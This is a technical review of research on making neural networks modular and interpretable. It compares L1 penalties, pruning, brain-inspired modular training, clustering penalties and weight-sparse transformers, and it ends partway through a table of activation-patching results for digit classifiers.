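The main networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and classified either handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Filan and colleagues trained them for 20 passes through the data, then for another 20 while pruning gradually to 90% zeros. Because the networks kept learning as they lost weights, this is close to the stronger baseline of pruning with retraining. The L1 networks used λ = 0.00005. These are the averages over five runs on the digits; dropout means switching off randomly chosen neurons during training:

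| Training | n-cut before pruning | n-cut after pruning | Shuffled copies after pruning | Test accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.02 | 8.88 | 9.18 | 98.4% |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 8.35 | 9.25 | 97.9% |
| L2 | 9.64 | 8.34 | 8.60 | 98.2% |
| L1 | 9.06 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 98.1% |

In the unpenalized network, most of the gain in modularity comes from sparsity. After pruning, its n-cut is about 1.4 below that of an untrained network, and shuffled copies, which keep the sparsity but lose the wiring, are 1.1 below. When networks were trained on random images with random labels, which they could not learn, the n-cut was 9.34 after pruning and 9.33 for the shuffled copies. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, says that pruning "only caused the increase in clusterability via sparsification". Learning does add a little modularity.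 With a random dataset small enough to memorize, the n-cut fell to 8.75, against 9.15 for the shuffled copies.

Pruning made every kind of network more clusterable except those trained with L1, whose n-cut rose from 9.06 to 10.06 on digits and from 8.41 to 9.94 on clothing, making them less clusterable. Filan and colleagues describe the L1 networks as the only fully connected ones that did not end up more clusterable than at initialization, although on average they were slightly more clusterable than untrained networks. Accuracy was slightly lower with L1 than without a penalty, at 98.1% against 98.4% on digits and 88.7% against 89.4% on clothing.

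The shuffled copies of the L1 digit networks had an n-cut of only 2.72, probably because they are a poor comparison rather than because L1 training works against modules. A weight leading into a neuron with no outgoing connections can't reduce the prediction error, so the penalty removes it. The weights that survive L1 therefore tend to form complete paths from pixels to outputs through a limited set of neurons. Shuffling scatters the same few large weights over the whole layer, where they form fragments that are very easy to separate but compute nothing useful. Pruning could have raised the n-cut for a similar reason. Neurons attached by a few faint weights are easy to separate into groups, and once pruning has cut them off completely, Filan and colleagues leave them out of the calculation.

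All the pruned networks had the same number of nonzero weights, yet their n-cuts ranged from 8.3 to 10.1, so the level of sparsity doesn't determine modularity. If BIMT's length-weighted penalty gave a digit classifier a high Q, sparsity alone wouldn't be enough to explain it. But Filan and colleagues tried only one value of λ for L1, so their experiment doesn't show how modular an L1 network can be at a given accuracy.

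The exception also disappears on other tasks. Filan and colleagues trained networks of the same size to take two numbers, x and y, and compute 512 polynomials built from the same few products, such as x²y. L1 with pruning gave the most clusterable networks. Their n-cut was 6.67, against 8.01 for pruning alone and 8.47 for shuffled copies of the L1 networks. If the groups have equal strength, the first two n-cuts correspond to a Q of about 0.36 and 0.25. But the L1 networks' test error was eight times as high (0.192 against 0.024), so the penalty may have been too strong for the task.

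In a version of VGG16 trained on small color photographs, adding L1 to pruning lowered the n-cut from 8.13 to 4.70 and accuracy from 90.9% to 88.1%. The shuffled copies again scored far lower than the trained network.

### Which weights serve which task

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) use a functional measure in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* and reach a more favorable conclusion about L1. Their main network has three hidden layers of 300 neurons. It receives two seven-bit numbers, a and b, and must compute the last seven bits of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) all at once. Each rule has its own outputs, but all five share the hidden neurons. Shi and colleagues also tried logical rules, arithmetic on pairs of digit images, and a small transformer, the type of network used in language models.

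To find the weights a rule depends on, they set each of the network's 194,700 weights to zero, one at a time, and measure the average squared change in that rule's outputs. In each layer they select the quarter of the weights with the largest effects, leaving out any whose effect is practically zero. They then delete all the other weights at once and report the remaining network's accuracy relative to the full network's accuracy on the same rule.

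They also compute a modularity score, M, for each layer of weights. Suppose a fraction p of a selected weight's total effect falls on each rule. With five rules, the weight's score is

z = (Σp² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

A weight that affects only one rule scores 1, one that affects two rules equally scores 0.375, and one that affects all five equally scores 0. M is the average score of the selected weights, with more influential weights counting for more.

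L1 raised M sharply, but mainly in the later layers. Without a penalty, the median M after 5,000 passes through the data was 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 in the three layers of weights leading into the hidden neurons. At a penalty strength of 1 on the paper's scale, it rose to 0.44 in the second layer and 0.48 in the third. The third layer reached 0.88 at a strength of 5 and 0.87 at a strength of 10. The first layer remained much less specialized. These medians are from 30 runs per setting, with each weight's effect estimated using gradients. Deleting the weights one by one instead gave the same pattern, with M leveling off between strengths 5 and 10.

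The form of the penalty also mattered. Shi and colleagues raised |w| in the penalty to the power 0.5, 1 or 2, keeping the strength the same. Powers of 0.5 and 1 gave small subnetworks that kept their rule's accuracy, with high M in the later layers. The L2 penalty (power 2) left much larger subnetworks that performed their own rule less well and had lower M. This fits the earlier two-input example, where L1 favored the modular solution and L2 did not.

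The selection method makes some of these results less impressive than they look. In an unpenalized network, each subnetwork contains about a quarter of the weights because that is the quota. Under a strong L1 penalty, fewer than a quarter of the weights may measurably affect a rule, and the method then keeps all the ones that do. Such a subnetwork should perform its own rule almost as well as the full network, whether or not it is separate from the others. A better test of separation is whether it fails at the other rules.

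Networks trained with sparsity and pruning but no positions form modules only to some extent. In two conditions of a further experiment, where one rule counted five times as much as the others in training, a subnetwork's relative accuracy was 0.16 to 0.19 higher on its own rule than on the other four. Shi and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of correct bits, so guessing scores about 50%. If the full network gets 78% right, a subnetwork that only guesses would still have a relative accuracy of about 0.64.

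The subnetworks can also work in new combinations. Shi and colleagues fed a and the addition subnetwork's output into the multiplication subnetwork to compute a(a + b) without retraining. At L1 strengths 5 and 10, the combined subnetworks matched or exceeded the full network on that rule. The combination also worked without an L1 penalty, but the subnetworks were much larger.

The accuracy lost to L1 is harder to determine, because dividing by the full network's accuracy cancels out any loss the penalty caused there. All 120 full networks in the recombination experiment, at L1 strengths from 0 to 10, got at least 78% of the bits right on a(a + b), but this doesn't isolate the effect of L1. In a separate comparison, one network trained on all five rules got 76% of the bits right on average, while five single-rule networks got 87%. All of them used L1, so the gap reflects the difficulty of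 learning five rules in one network rather than the effect of the penalty.

### Sparse language models

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, enforced sparsity much more strictly. They trained transformers to predict the next piece of Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, which amounts to magnitude pruning throughout training, with no L1 penalty. A deleted weight could return if later updates made it large enough. The number of weights allowed to be nonzero fell gradually, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Training also forced about three-quarters of the neuron activations to zero.

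Gao and colleagues look for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, rather than dividing the models into modules. A circuit is a set of neurons and connections that can do the task while every other neuron stays fixed at its average activity. One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. At the same overall prediction error, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

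The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and a later component copies the right type to the end. Gao and colleagues can draw the whole circuit in one readable diagram, although the neurons never had positions. The circuit is fairly isolated, with 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the model. A circuit for counting nested brackets is less isolated, with 283 connections between its six main components and the rest. Follow-up work, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

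Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and better predictions, so comparing models of only one size can overstate how much sparsity harms predictions. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

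### Rewarding clusters directly

Other methods build modules into the training objective without using coordinates. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, assign neurons to groups of equal size before training. For each layer of weights, they define clusterability C as the sum of the squared weights inside groups divided by the sum of all squared weights. Training then minimizes

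prediction error − λC

with λ = 40 in the reported runs. C is a ratio, so shrinking every weight equally gains nothing. The network has to move strength from connections between groups to connections within them. This resembles a length-weighted penalty with only two lengths, a short one inside each group and a long one everywhere else. It gives neurons in different groups different roles in the training objective, but it doesn't place the groups or the neurons in any order.

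A small transformer trained this way solved modular addition completely with all its weight strength inside groups, so full separation did not reduce accuracy on that task. For GPT-2 small, an early language model, Golechha and colleagues increased clusterability in each layer only until performance began to suffer. This limit varied between layers and was generally higher for the weights leading into a block of neurons than for those leading out. Their results therefore don't show how much performance GPT-2 small would lose if its groups were completely separated.

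The groups also took on different functions. In an image classifier with four groups, one group alone could recognize deer, and accuracy on deer dropped when the researchers switched that group off. After further training with the clustering term, GPT-2 needed only one or two of its four groups for most text samples, whereas after the same training without the term, it needed three or four for a large fraction of them.

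Filan and colleagues tested a penalty that does not specify the groups in advance. Spectral clustering uses a matrix whose lowest eigenvalues are small when a network is easy to divide, so they added the second, third and fourth eigenvalues to the training cost. In a small digit classifier, the penalty lowered the n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93 before pruning, with no loss of accuracy. After pruning, it lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, but accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

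The researchers had more success by changing only the starting weights. They gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, multiplied every weight between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, and multiplied the others by 0.6. They then trained and pruned as usual. On digits, the final n-cut was 5.75, compared with 8.88 from an ordinary start, and accuracy was 98.3% instead of 98.4%. With groups of equal strength, the lower n-cut corresponds to a Q of about 0.44. The training loss was symmetric throughout, so breaking the symmetry at the start was enough to produce a structurally modular network with almost no loss of accuracy. But the researchers imposed those modules through the starting weights, and the n-cut doesn't measure whether each one took on a distinct part of the task. The same method had little effect in convolutional networks, which are designed for images.

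Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, let training find the groups by adding random noise to each neuron's activity. The network had to learn four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output. When more active neurons had more noise, the weights separated into four groups, one per function. When the noise had the same size everywhere, they didn't. A calculation for a network with one hidden layer suggests why. With noise of strength σ, and variance proportional to the neuron's activity h raised to the power α, the expected extra error is

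σ² Σ w²|h|^α

where w is a weight leading out of the neuron. For constant noise, α is 0 and the sum is an L2 penalty, which doesn't make mixing the functions more expensive. For α above 0, large weights on active neurons become expensive. Stronger noise gave clearer groups and higher test error, and Qian and colleagues ran their main simulations near the balance point between the two.

### Why the results differ

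Some of the disagreement comes from the measures. If all five of Shi and colleagues' rules shared a network's early layers, but each neuron in the last hidden layer fed a single rule, M in that last layer would be 1, because any weight into a neuron there would affect only that neuron's rule. The early layers could still be densely connected, giving the whole network a poor n-cut. Something like this probably happened in the L1 networks, where M was high only in the later layers. Gao and colleagues' circuits can also be small and still overlap, since two tasks can use the same neurons.

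The tasks also differ in whether they have parts that a network can compute separately. The retina task, the five rules and the polynomials do, whereas the ten digit classes rely on overlapping strokes and pixels. Filan and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by placing two digits side by side. In one version, the network had to report the last digit of their sum, so it was useful to process the halves separately. In the other, both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. After pruning, the n-cut of the networks that added digits was 0.72 below that of their shuffled copies, compared with 0.11 for the networks that named them. With clothing images, the differences were 0.41 and 0.35 respectively, so the effect of the task isn't always large.

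How easily a network can be divided into modules also depends on how sparse it is. At 90% zeros, a neuron in a layer of 256 still has about 26 connections to the next layer, and a random network with that many connections can't be divided into modules without cutting many of them. At 99.9% zeros, most neurons have only a few connections, and small circuits are much easier to isolate. With L1, many of the weights that survive pruning may be tiny, so two networks with the same number of nonzero weights can differ greatly in how many of those weights matter.

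Researchers also describe similar findings differently. Golechha and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks are not modular, because splitting a layer of an image classifier into two groups left only 60% of the squared weight inside the groups, compared with 50% by chance. Filan and colleagues stress that their networks were often more clusterable than all 50 shuffled copies. Both can be right, because a very reliable difference can still be small. The pruned digit classifier trained without a penalty was more clusterable than its shuffled copies in all five runs, but its n-cut corresponds to a Q of only about 0.18, well below Newman's benchmark of 0.3.

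None of these experiments traces a trade-off frontier between accuracy and Q for L1. Filan and colleagues used a single λ, and Shi and colleagues varied the strength but reported mostly relative accuracy. Gao and colleagues did trace a frontier, but they used hard pruning instead of L1 and measured circuit size instead of Q. The tasks and measures in these experiments also differ from those in the BIMT experiments, whereas the spatial studies used the same tasks and measures for their L1 groups as for their length-weighted networks.

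## Brain-inspired modular training against its own ablations

Liu and colleagues compared BIMT with plain L1 twice. For the preprint, they trained networks on one small regression problem using all five training methods. This comparison separates the effects of length weighting and swapping, but much of the evidence is visual. For the journal version, they added tables of numerical L1 results on eight tasks, but left out the two intermediate methods, L1 + local and L1 + swap.

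### One regression problem, five training methods

The regression problem has four inputs and two outputs:

y₁ = x₁x₄ + x₂x₃

y₂ = x₁x₄ − x₂x₃

Both outputs depend on the same two products, x₁x₄ and x₂x₃. A tidy network with two hidden layers would compute each product in a separate group of neurons, then combine them at the outputs.

The unpenalized network looks the most complicated of the five when drawn. The L1-only drawing is reasonably sparse, but Liu and colleagues see no modules in it. They find L1 + local and L1 + swap reasonably interpretable, although L1 + local still has some long connections. The BIMT drawing is the simplest and clearly shows two parallel modules.

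"Seeing is Believing" attributes the long connections in the L1 + local network to gradient descent getting stuck. The order of the inputs probably contributes too. If the inputs start in numerical order, x₁ and x₄ sit at opposite ends of their line, so a hidden neuron connected to both has at least one long connection. BIMT can reorder the inputs to x₁, x₄, x₂, x₃, which puts x₁ next to x₄ and x₂ next to x₃, but L1 + local can't. Training L1 + local with the inputs already in that order would show how much of the visual difference between the two networks comes from input order.

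### Judging the networks by eye

Line thickness is scaled to each layer's largest weight, so many faint lines can together represent a lot of weight. Suppose a layer's largest weight is 4 and a hundred others have an absolute value of 0.04. Those hundred lines are 1% as thick as the thickest and practically invisible, but their total absolute weight equals that of the one visible line. If the largest weight were also 0.04, the same hundred connections would appear as a dense web. A drawing can therefore look sparse because a layer has one very large weight, and it doesn't show whether one layer's weights are much smaller than another's. Newman modularity, Q, includes the faint connections at their full weight, so a network can look more modular than its Q indicates.

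For BIMT networks, the visible lines do seem to account for most of the computation. In one formula-fitting task, the network has to compute squares of its inputs. Liu and colleagues read this expression off the trained weights:

x² ≈ 0.35σ[1.41σ(2.64x) + 1.99σ(−1.80x + 0.05)]

Here σ is the SiLU function, σ(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which every hidden neuron applies to its total. The expression uses only three hidden neurons and gives 0.985 at x = 1, 0.244 at x = 0.5 and 0.009 at x = 0, where the correct values are 1, 0.25 and 0. In a small classifier, they also deleted the visible weights one at a time, and each deletion caused classification errors. They describe these checks only for BIMT networks, so it is less clear how much the faint lines matter in the L1 drawing.

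The L1 drawing also shows its neurons in random order. Without a post-hoc layout, the visible differences between it and the BIMT drawing reflect both how the neurons are connected and how they are arranged.

### Test loss and pruning

Test loss and pruning results don't depend on how the network is drawn. The unpenalized network had the lowest test loss, followed by BIMT and then L1. Liu and colleagues call BIMT's drop in performance relative to the unpenalized network "small" in the preprint and "moderate" in the journal version.

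BIMT and L1 + local gave the best pruning frontiers, with a lower test loss than L1 alone for the same number of remaining parameters. L1 + swap was not among the best, which fits the earlier argument that swapping under a uniform penalty only renumbers the neurons. L1 + local does well without any swaps, which is the paper's best evidence that length weighting changes the network itself.

Penalizing some weights more than others could make a network sparser simply by breaking ties between equally good sets of weights. Suppose two hidden neurons always have the same activity, and a neuron in the next layer needs a total weight of 1 from them. A uniform L1 penalty is the same for weights of 1 and 0 as for weights of 0.5 and 0.5. A length-weighted penalty is lowest when all the weight comes from the nearer neuron, which leaves one connection instead of two. Unequal penalties unrelated to distance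 would break the tie just as well.

Shrinkage is another possible explanation, because the pruning test doesn't retrain the networks to let useful weights recover. If the penalty per unit of weight was higher in the L1 network than on BIMT's short connections, the L1 network's surviving weights would have shrunk more, making its whole frontier worse. That would also explain why L1 had a higher test loss than BIMT before pruning. Retraining every pruned network without a penalty would remove this disadvantage.

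The regression comparison covers a single task, and Liu and colleagues mention no repeat runs or search over λ for each method. The frontier from pruning one L1 network may not be the best L1 can achieve, because training with a different λ might give a lower loss at the same number of parameters. Liu and colleagues describe the result as an illustration and leave a full study of BIMT as a pruning method to later work.

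### Q on eight tasks

The preprint's performance table compares BIMT only with training without BIMT. A reviewer for the journal questioned whether some of the networks had modules, and suggested measuring Q and repeating the runs with different random seeds. In the published review record, Liu and colleagues agree to both. The settings stated for BIMT are the same in the preprint and the journal version, so Liu and colleagues probably didn't tune the method to score well on Q.

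Three of the eight tasks involve fitting formulas:

- First formula: y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³, which use separate inputs.
- Second formula: x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², which share squares.
- Third formula: the square root of (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)².

Two moons is a classification task with two interlocking crescents of points. In modular addition, the network must compute the remainder of a + b after division by 59, and in the permutation task, it must compute the result of applying two reorderings of four objects in succession. For in-context regression, a small transformer is given one example of y = wx and must predict y for a new x. The last task is classifying the handwritten digits in MNIST.

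Liu and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of Q over five seeds. The last column below gives L1's gain in Q over no penalty as a percentage of BIMT's gain. For the first formula, this is (0.512 − 0.207)/(0.581 − 0.207) = 82%.

| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT | Share of BIMT's gain reached by L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First formula | 0.207 ± 0.025 | 0.512 ± 0.042 | 0.581 ± 0.042 | 82% |
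| Second formula | 0.151 ± 0.015 | 0.456 ± 0.035 | 0.543 ± 0.063 | 78% |
| Third formula | 0.145 ± 0.023 | 0.328 ± 0.027 | 0.392 ± 0.021 | 74% |
| Two moons | 0.291 ± 0.032 | 0.289 ± 0.016 | 0.338 ± 0.039 | about zero |
| Modular addition | 0.194 ± 0.028 | 0.435 ± 0.028 | 0.535 ± 0.027 | 71% |
| Permutations | 0.129 ± 0.012 | 0.371 ± 0.031 | 0.634 ± 0.043 | 48% |
| In-context regression | 0.085 ± 0.014 | 0.083 ± 0.010 | 0.161 ± 0.013 | about zero |
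| MNIST | 0.073 ± 0.005 | 0.099 ± 0.008 | 0.238 ± 0.021 | 16% |

BIMT has the highest Q on every task, but L1 provides most of the gain on four of them and about half on a fifth. L1's total gain over all eight tasks is 60% of BIMT's. BIMT networks are modular on six tasks by Newman's benchmark of 0.3, and L1 networks are modular on five of those six. Unpenalized networks average below 0.3 on every task. The visual judgment that L1 networks aren't modular therefore seems too harsh, at least beyond the toy regression.

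Seed noise probably doesn't explain BIMT's lead over L1. The gap in Q is 2.6 to 2.7 times its standard error on the first two formulas and on two moons, about 4 times on the third formula, and 6 to 14 times on the other four tasks. With five seeds per method, a gap of 2.6 standard errors is only suggestive, but BIMT leads on all eight tasks. The shares are imprecise, with standard errors of about 5 to 7 percentage points for each of the three formulas and modular addition.

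A higher Q doesn't always mean that a network separates the parts a task suggests more cleanly. The first formula splits into two independent halves, but no division into two groups can score above 0.5. L1 averages 0.512 and BIMT 0.581, so at least some runs of each must have three or more groups. The extra groups could be meaningful, since a network can compute x₂² and sin(πx₄) separately before adding them, or they could be arbitrary divisions of sparse connections. Because both averages are above 0.5, either kind of group could account for BIMT's lead on this task.

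On two moons, the BIMT network ends up with six useful hidden neurons and a modularity Q of only 0.338. Its drawing is easy to read because the network is tiny, but a network that small has little to divide into modules, so a readable drawing evidently does not imply a high Q. L1 gives the same Q as training without a penalty.

For the digits, BIMT's large lead may come partly from local wiring. Image pixels keep their natural positions, so the penalty favors connecting each hidden neuron to a small patch of the image. As with the chain of neurons described earlier, a network of overlapping patches can have a fairly high Q without distinct parts. Liu and colleagues also observe that networks trained with BIMT ignore edge pixels that are always zero. Any L1 penalty, with or without length weighting, will push the weights from those pixels toward zero because they never affect the output.

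Liu and colleagues don't explain in the main text how they chose the groups or handled negative weights. As long as the procedure was the same throughout, the omission matters more for the absolute values of Q than for the ranking.

### What BIMT costs compared with L1

Liu and colleagues used the same five-seed design for performance. The tasks with a loss are scored so that lower is better, and the rest by the percentage of correct answers:

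| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT | BIMT compared with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First formula (loss × 10³) | 5.2 ± 1.0 | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 7.4 ± 1.0 | 6% lower |
| Second formula (loss × 10⁵) | 1.1 ± 0.4 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 8.0 ± 1.5 | 6.7 times as high |
| Third formula (loss × 10⁴) | 1.2 ± 0.5 | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 13 ± 3 | 7.2 times as high |
| Two moons (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 100% | equal |
| Modular addition (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 100% | equal |
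| Permutations (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 100% | equal |
| In-context regression (loss × 10⁵) | 7.8 ± 1.8 | 7.2 ± 1.0 | 18 ± 4 | 2.5 times as high |
| MNIST (accuracy) | 98.5 ± 0.2% | 98.4 ± 0.3% | 98.2 ± 0.3% | 0.2 points lower |

The differences on the first formula and MNIST are within the noise. On the second and third formulas and in-context regression, BIMT is clearly less accurate than L1. On the third formula, BIMT's loss corresponds to a typical error of about 0.036, compared with 0.013 for L1, in a quantity that ranges from 0 to 2.8. L1 reaches 74% of the gain in Q while losing much less accuracy, though the lost accuracy might not matter to someone who only wants to see how the network is organized.

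All the substantial drops in performance appear on tasks scored by loss. Three tasks reach 100% accuracy under every method, but a classifier can keep that accuracy while becoming less confident in its right answers. In the review record, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that "hard or soft metrics may behave differently". Reporting the cross-entropy loss, which falls as a classifier assigns more probability to the right answer, might reveal drops in performance that don't show up in accuracy.

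Some of the rise in loss probably comes from having so few neurons. The three-neuron expression for x² is off by up to about 0.025 at the points −1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The full network's typical error on the second formula is about 0.009, so errors of this kind could account for much of its loss. An L1 network with equally few neurons would have the same problem. Using distances therefore didn't necessarily cause the rise in loss, and a more accurate L1 network may have kept more neurons.

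### Were the penalties equally strong?

The tables don't compare the methods at equal sparsity or equal accuracy. They omit the number of weights remaining after pruning and give only one result per method for each task, rather than a frontier between sparsity and accuracy. The strength of the L1 penalty is also uncertain. The article's main text lists λ for BIMT but gives no separate value for L1, and the notebooks listed with KindXiaoming's public code don't include a separate notebook for the L1 baseline.

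There are at least two natural ways to set up that baseline. One is to set A to 0 in BIMT and change nothing else, which makes the penalty several times weaker on a dense formula-fitting network, as explained earlier. The other is to use a standard L1 penalty of strength λ, which corresponds to y* = 1. Since BIMT sets y* to 0.1, this L1 penalty is ten times as strong as the one BIMT applies to a connection straight across.

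The results don't settle whether the L1 penalty was weak or strong. On the second formula, L1 has almost the same loss as no penalty, while BIMT's loss is nearly seven times higher, which suggests a weak L1 penalty. In the toy regression, L1 has a higher loss than BIMT, which suggests a strong one. On in-context regression, L1 differs little from no penalty in either loss or Q. The penalty may have removed many weights without affecting either figure, or it may have been too weak to do much.

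Even the stated values of λ need interpretation. For digits, λ rises in steps from 0.001 to 0.3, with y* = 0.5. Read literally, the published formula adds a penalty of at least 0.15 per unit of absolute weight in the last stage. If the target output is 1 for the right digit and 0 for the other nine, a network with every weight and bias at zero has a mean squared error of 0.1. Any network whose absolute weights add up to more than about 0.67 would have a higher training loss than this one, so training should have shrunk the weights until the network could no longer classify digits. Since BIMT reached 98.2% accuracy, the code probably averages the penalty over the weights or otherwise rescales it. Someone who reproduced the L1 baseline from the formula alone could easily end up with a very different penalty strength.

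A stronger penalty could explain BIMT's higher loss without any contribution from geometry. In the one-weight example from the start, shrinking a useful weight by λ adds ½λ² to the prediction error, so doubling the penalty quadruples the added error. On the third formula, BIMT adds about 0.00118 to the unpenalized loss and L1 adds about 0.00006, a ratio of 20. If shrinkage were the only cause, a penalty about 4.4 times as strong on the surviving weights would produce this ratio. This estimate is rough because L1's added loss is too small to measure well from five runs.

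The tables also show considerable room to strengthen the L1 penalty, which might make the L1 networks more modular. On the second formula, L1's loss could rise almost sevenfold before it matched BIMT's, and its Q would need to rise by only 0.087 to match. On the third, the loss could rise sevenfold, and the gap in Q is 0.064. On modular addition and permutations, the penalty could be increased until accuracy dropped below 100%, though the gap in Q on permutations is much larger, at 0.263. A stronger penalty might close some of these gaps, or it might ruin the networks first.

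The results on the first formula and MNIST are stronger evidence for BIMT, because it has the higher Q there with no clear loss of performance. On MNIST the gap in Q is 0.139, about 14 standard errors. But L1's small effect on MNIST may be specific to these settings. In the digit classifiers that Filan and colleagues trained, L1 also lowered the normalized cut before pruning. If the groups have equal strength, that drop corresponds to a rise in Q from about 0.08 to 0.16, about three times the 0.026 rise here. The two experiments aren't directly comparable because their architectures and groupings differ, but L1's 16% share of the rise in Q is unlikely to hold for digit classifiers in general.

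### Q and sparsity

Equal penalties would still not guarantee equal sparsity, and sparsity alone can raise Q. For example, consider an untrained network with two layers of four neurons, where the neurons have no positions. If all 16 possible connections are present at equal strength, no grouping of the neurons gives a Q above 0. If only eight connections remain and they form a single ring through all the neurons, the best Q is 0.28. If only four remain, each joining a separate pair, the best Q is 0.75.

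BIMT's networks may well have been sparser than the L1 networks. In the toy regression, they had a lower loss than L1 at the same number of parameters, and in the permutation task, Liu and colleagues found only nine active neurons in the layer that represents the inputs. If the L1 network for permutations used many more, some of BIMT's lead of 0.263 would reflect its smaller size. However, a small network doesn't always have a high Q, since the two-moons network is extremely small and has only a modest Q.

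If length weighting finds sparser networks than any L1 penalty can at the same accuracy, that is a benefit of length weighting, even if the higher Q follows from sparsity. The pruning frontier is slight evidence of such a benefit on one task. The eight-task tables can't confirm it because they don't report each network's sparsity or what L1 could achieve with a better λ.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge much of this in the review record. When a reviewer asked whether BIMT was useful if it reduced performance, they replied that BIMT encourages both sparsity and modularity, so it is unclear which causes the loss. They added that the answer may depend on whether the task has a modular structure and on how closely sparsity and modularity are related, and they left these questions to future work.

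Adding L1 + local to the tables would show how much of BIMT's gain in Q comes from the penalty and how much from the swaps. Adding L1 + swap would check the procedure, since its results should match those of plain L1.

### Seeds, size and choice of geometry

The drawings vary considerably from run to run. Liu and colleagues think this happens because training has many branching points, where a tiny change leads to a different solution. Across seeds, their modular-addition networks differed in detail but kept a similar tree-like form. The number of modules was usually odd, and a pattern of three neurons feeding one appeared repeatedly. A single BIMT drawing is therefore a better guide to a solution's general form than to its exact wiring. The same caution applies to the toy regression, which has only one drawing for each of the five methods.

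The length-weighted penalty doesn't make Q more repeatable, although it breaks the symmetry between neurons. BIMT's standard deviation is larger than L1's on five tasks, equal on one and smaller on two. Liu and colleagues would like a theory of which networks count as equivalent, to distinguish superficial differences between runs from fundamental ones. In the simplest case, equivalent networks differ only in how their neurons are numbered, but two networks may also solve a task in the same way with slightly different weights.

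Liu and colleagues listed small scale as the first limitation. A drawing is useful only when a reader can follow its lines. Another reviewer noted that the digit network was already harder to interpret than the others, and expected larger networks to vary more between runs. Liu and colleagues suggested building a hierarchy into the method, so that complicated modules divide into simpler ones.

BIMT also requires users to choose a space and place the neurons in it. Liu and colleagues note that this may require prior knowledge of the task, as it does when pixels keep their places in an image. The layout could be an advantage for neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the brain's physical organization and has connections with real lengths. Swapping neurons also takes additional computation. Plain L1 needs neither a layout nor swaps, so for someone who only wants a higher Q, BIMT is worth the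 extra work only if its gain over L1 is large enough.

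## Circuit discovery in digit classifiers

Connectivity drawings and Newman modularity describe how a network is wired, but not how easily someone could find the neurons behind a particular ability. Nainani tested this by training an MNIST digit classifier with each of the five methods and searching each network for the neurons that detect circles or straight lines. Unlike the eight-task tables, this comparison includes L1 + local and L1 + swap. All the networks are fully connected and use the default settings from the BIMT code.

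### How the search works

The search uses activation patching, which copies a neuron's activity from one run of a network into another. It needs a "clean" image that has the feature of interest and a "corrupted" image that lacks it. For circles, Nainani paired 8 with 3 and 6 with 5. The steps are:

1. Run the network on the clean image, such as an 8, and save every neuron's activity and the ten outputs.
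2. Run it on the corrupted image, such as a 3, but replace one neuron's activity with the saved value.
3. Measure how far the new outputs are from those for the clean image.
4. Repeat this for every neuron over many images, and keep the k neurons in each layer with the smallest average distance.

The selected neurons and their connections form the circuit. Nainani calls the distance in step 3 the logit difference. It is the square root of the sum of squared differences between two sets of logits, which are the classifier's raw output scores, one for each digit.

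Suppose a network has only two outputs, for 3 and 8. It gives (0.1, 0.9) for the clean 8 and (0.9, 0.1) for the corrupted 3, which are 1.13 apart. Patching neuron A changes the corrupted output to (0.5, 0.6), which is 0.5 from the clean output. Patching neuron B changes it to (0.9, 0.2), which is 1.06 from the clean output. The search therefore ranks A above B.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define the logit difference in the usual way, as the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's score, so a higher value is better. In the example, it is 0.8 for the clean image, −0.8 for the corrupted one and 0.1 after patching A. A lower value is better in Nainani's version, which also counts changes in the scores of the eight digits not being compared.

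Patching clean activity into a corrupted run shows whether a neuron is sufficient to restore the clean result, not whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a neuron C that responds only when A and B are both active. Restoring A or B alone does nothing, because the other still has its corrupted value. Only patching C has an effect, so the search misses A and B. Patching corrupted activity into a clean run would find all three, but Nainani avoided it because it can miss neurons that have backups.

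The image pairs also limit what the search can identify. An 8 differs from a 3 in more than its closed loops, and any neuron that helps tell the two digits apart can enter the "circle" circuit. For straight lines, the example pair is a clean 4 and a corrupted 9. Nainani lists 9 among the digits that contain circles, so a neuron that detects the absence of a circle could also score well on this test.

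### Results for the five networks

After the search, Nainani compared each circuit's outputs with those of the full network, again using the distance between logits. In the table, a lower logit difference means a closer match, and higher sparsity means the circuit contains fewer of the possible connections. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Subtask | Training | Logit difference | Circuit sparsity | Search time (seconds) |
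|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 0.986 | 93.8 |
| Circles | L1 + local | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 0.982 | 94.3 |
| Circles | L1 + swap | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 0.963 | 94.8 |
| Circles | L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 0.955 | 94.3 |
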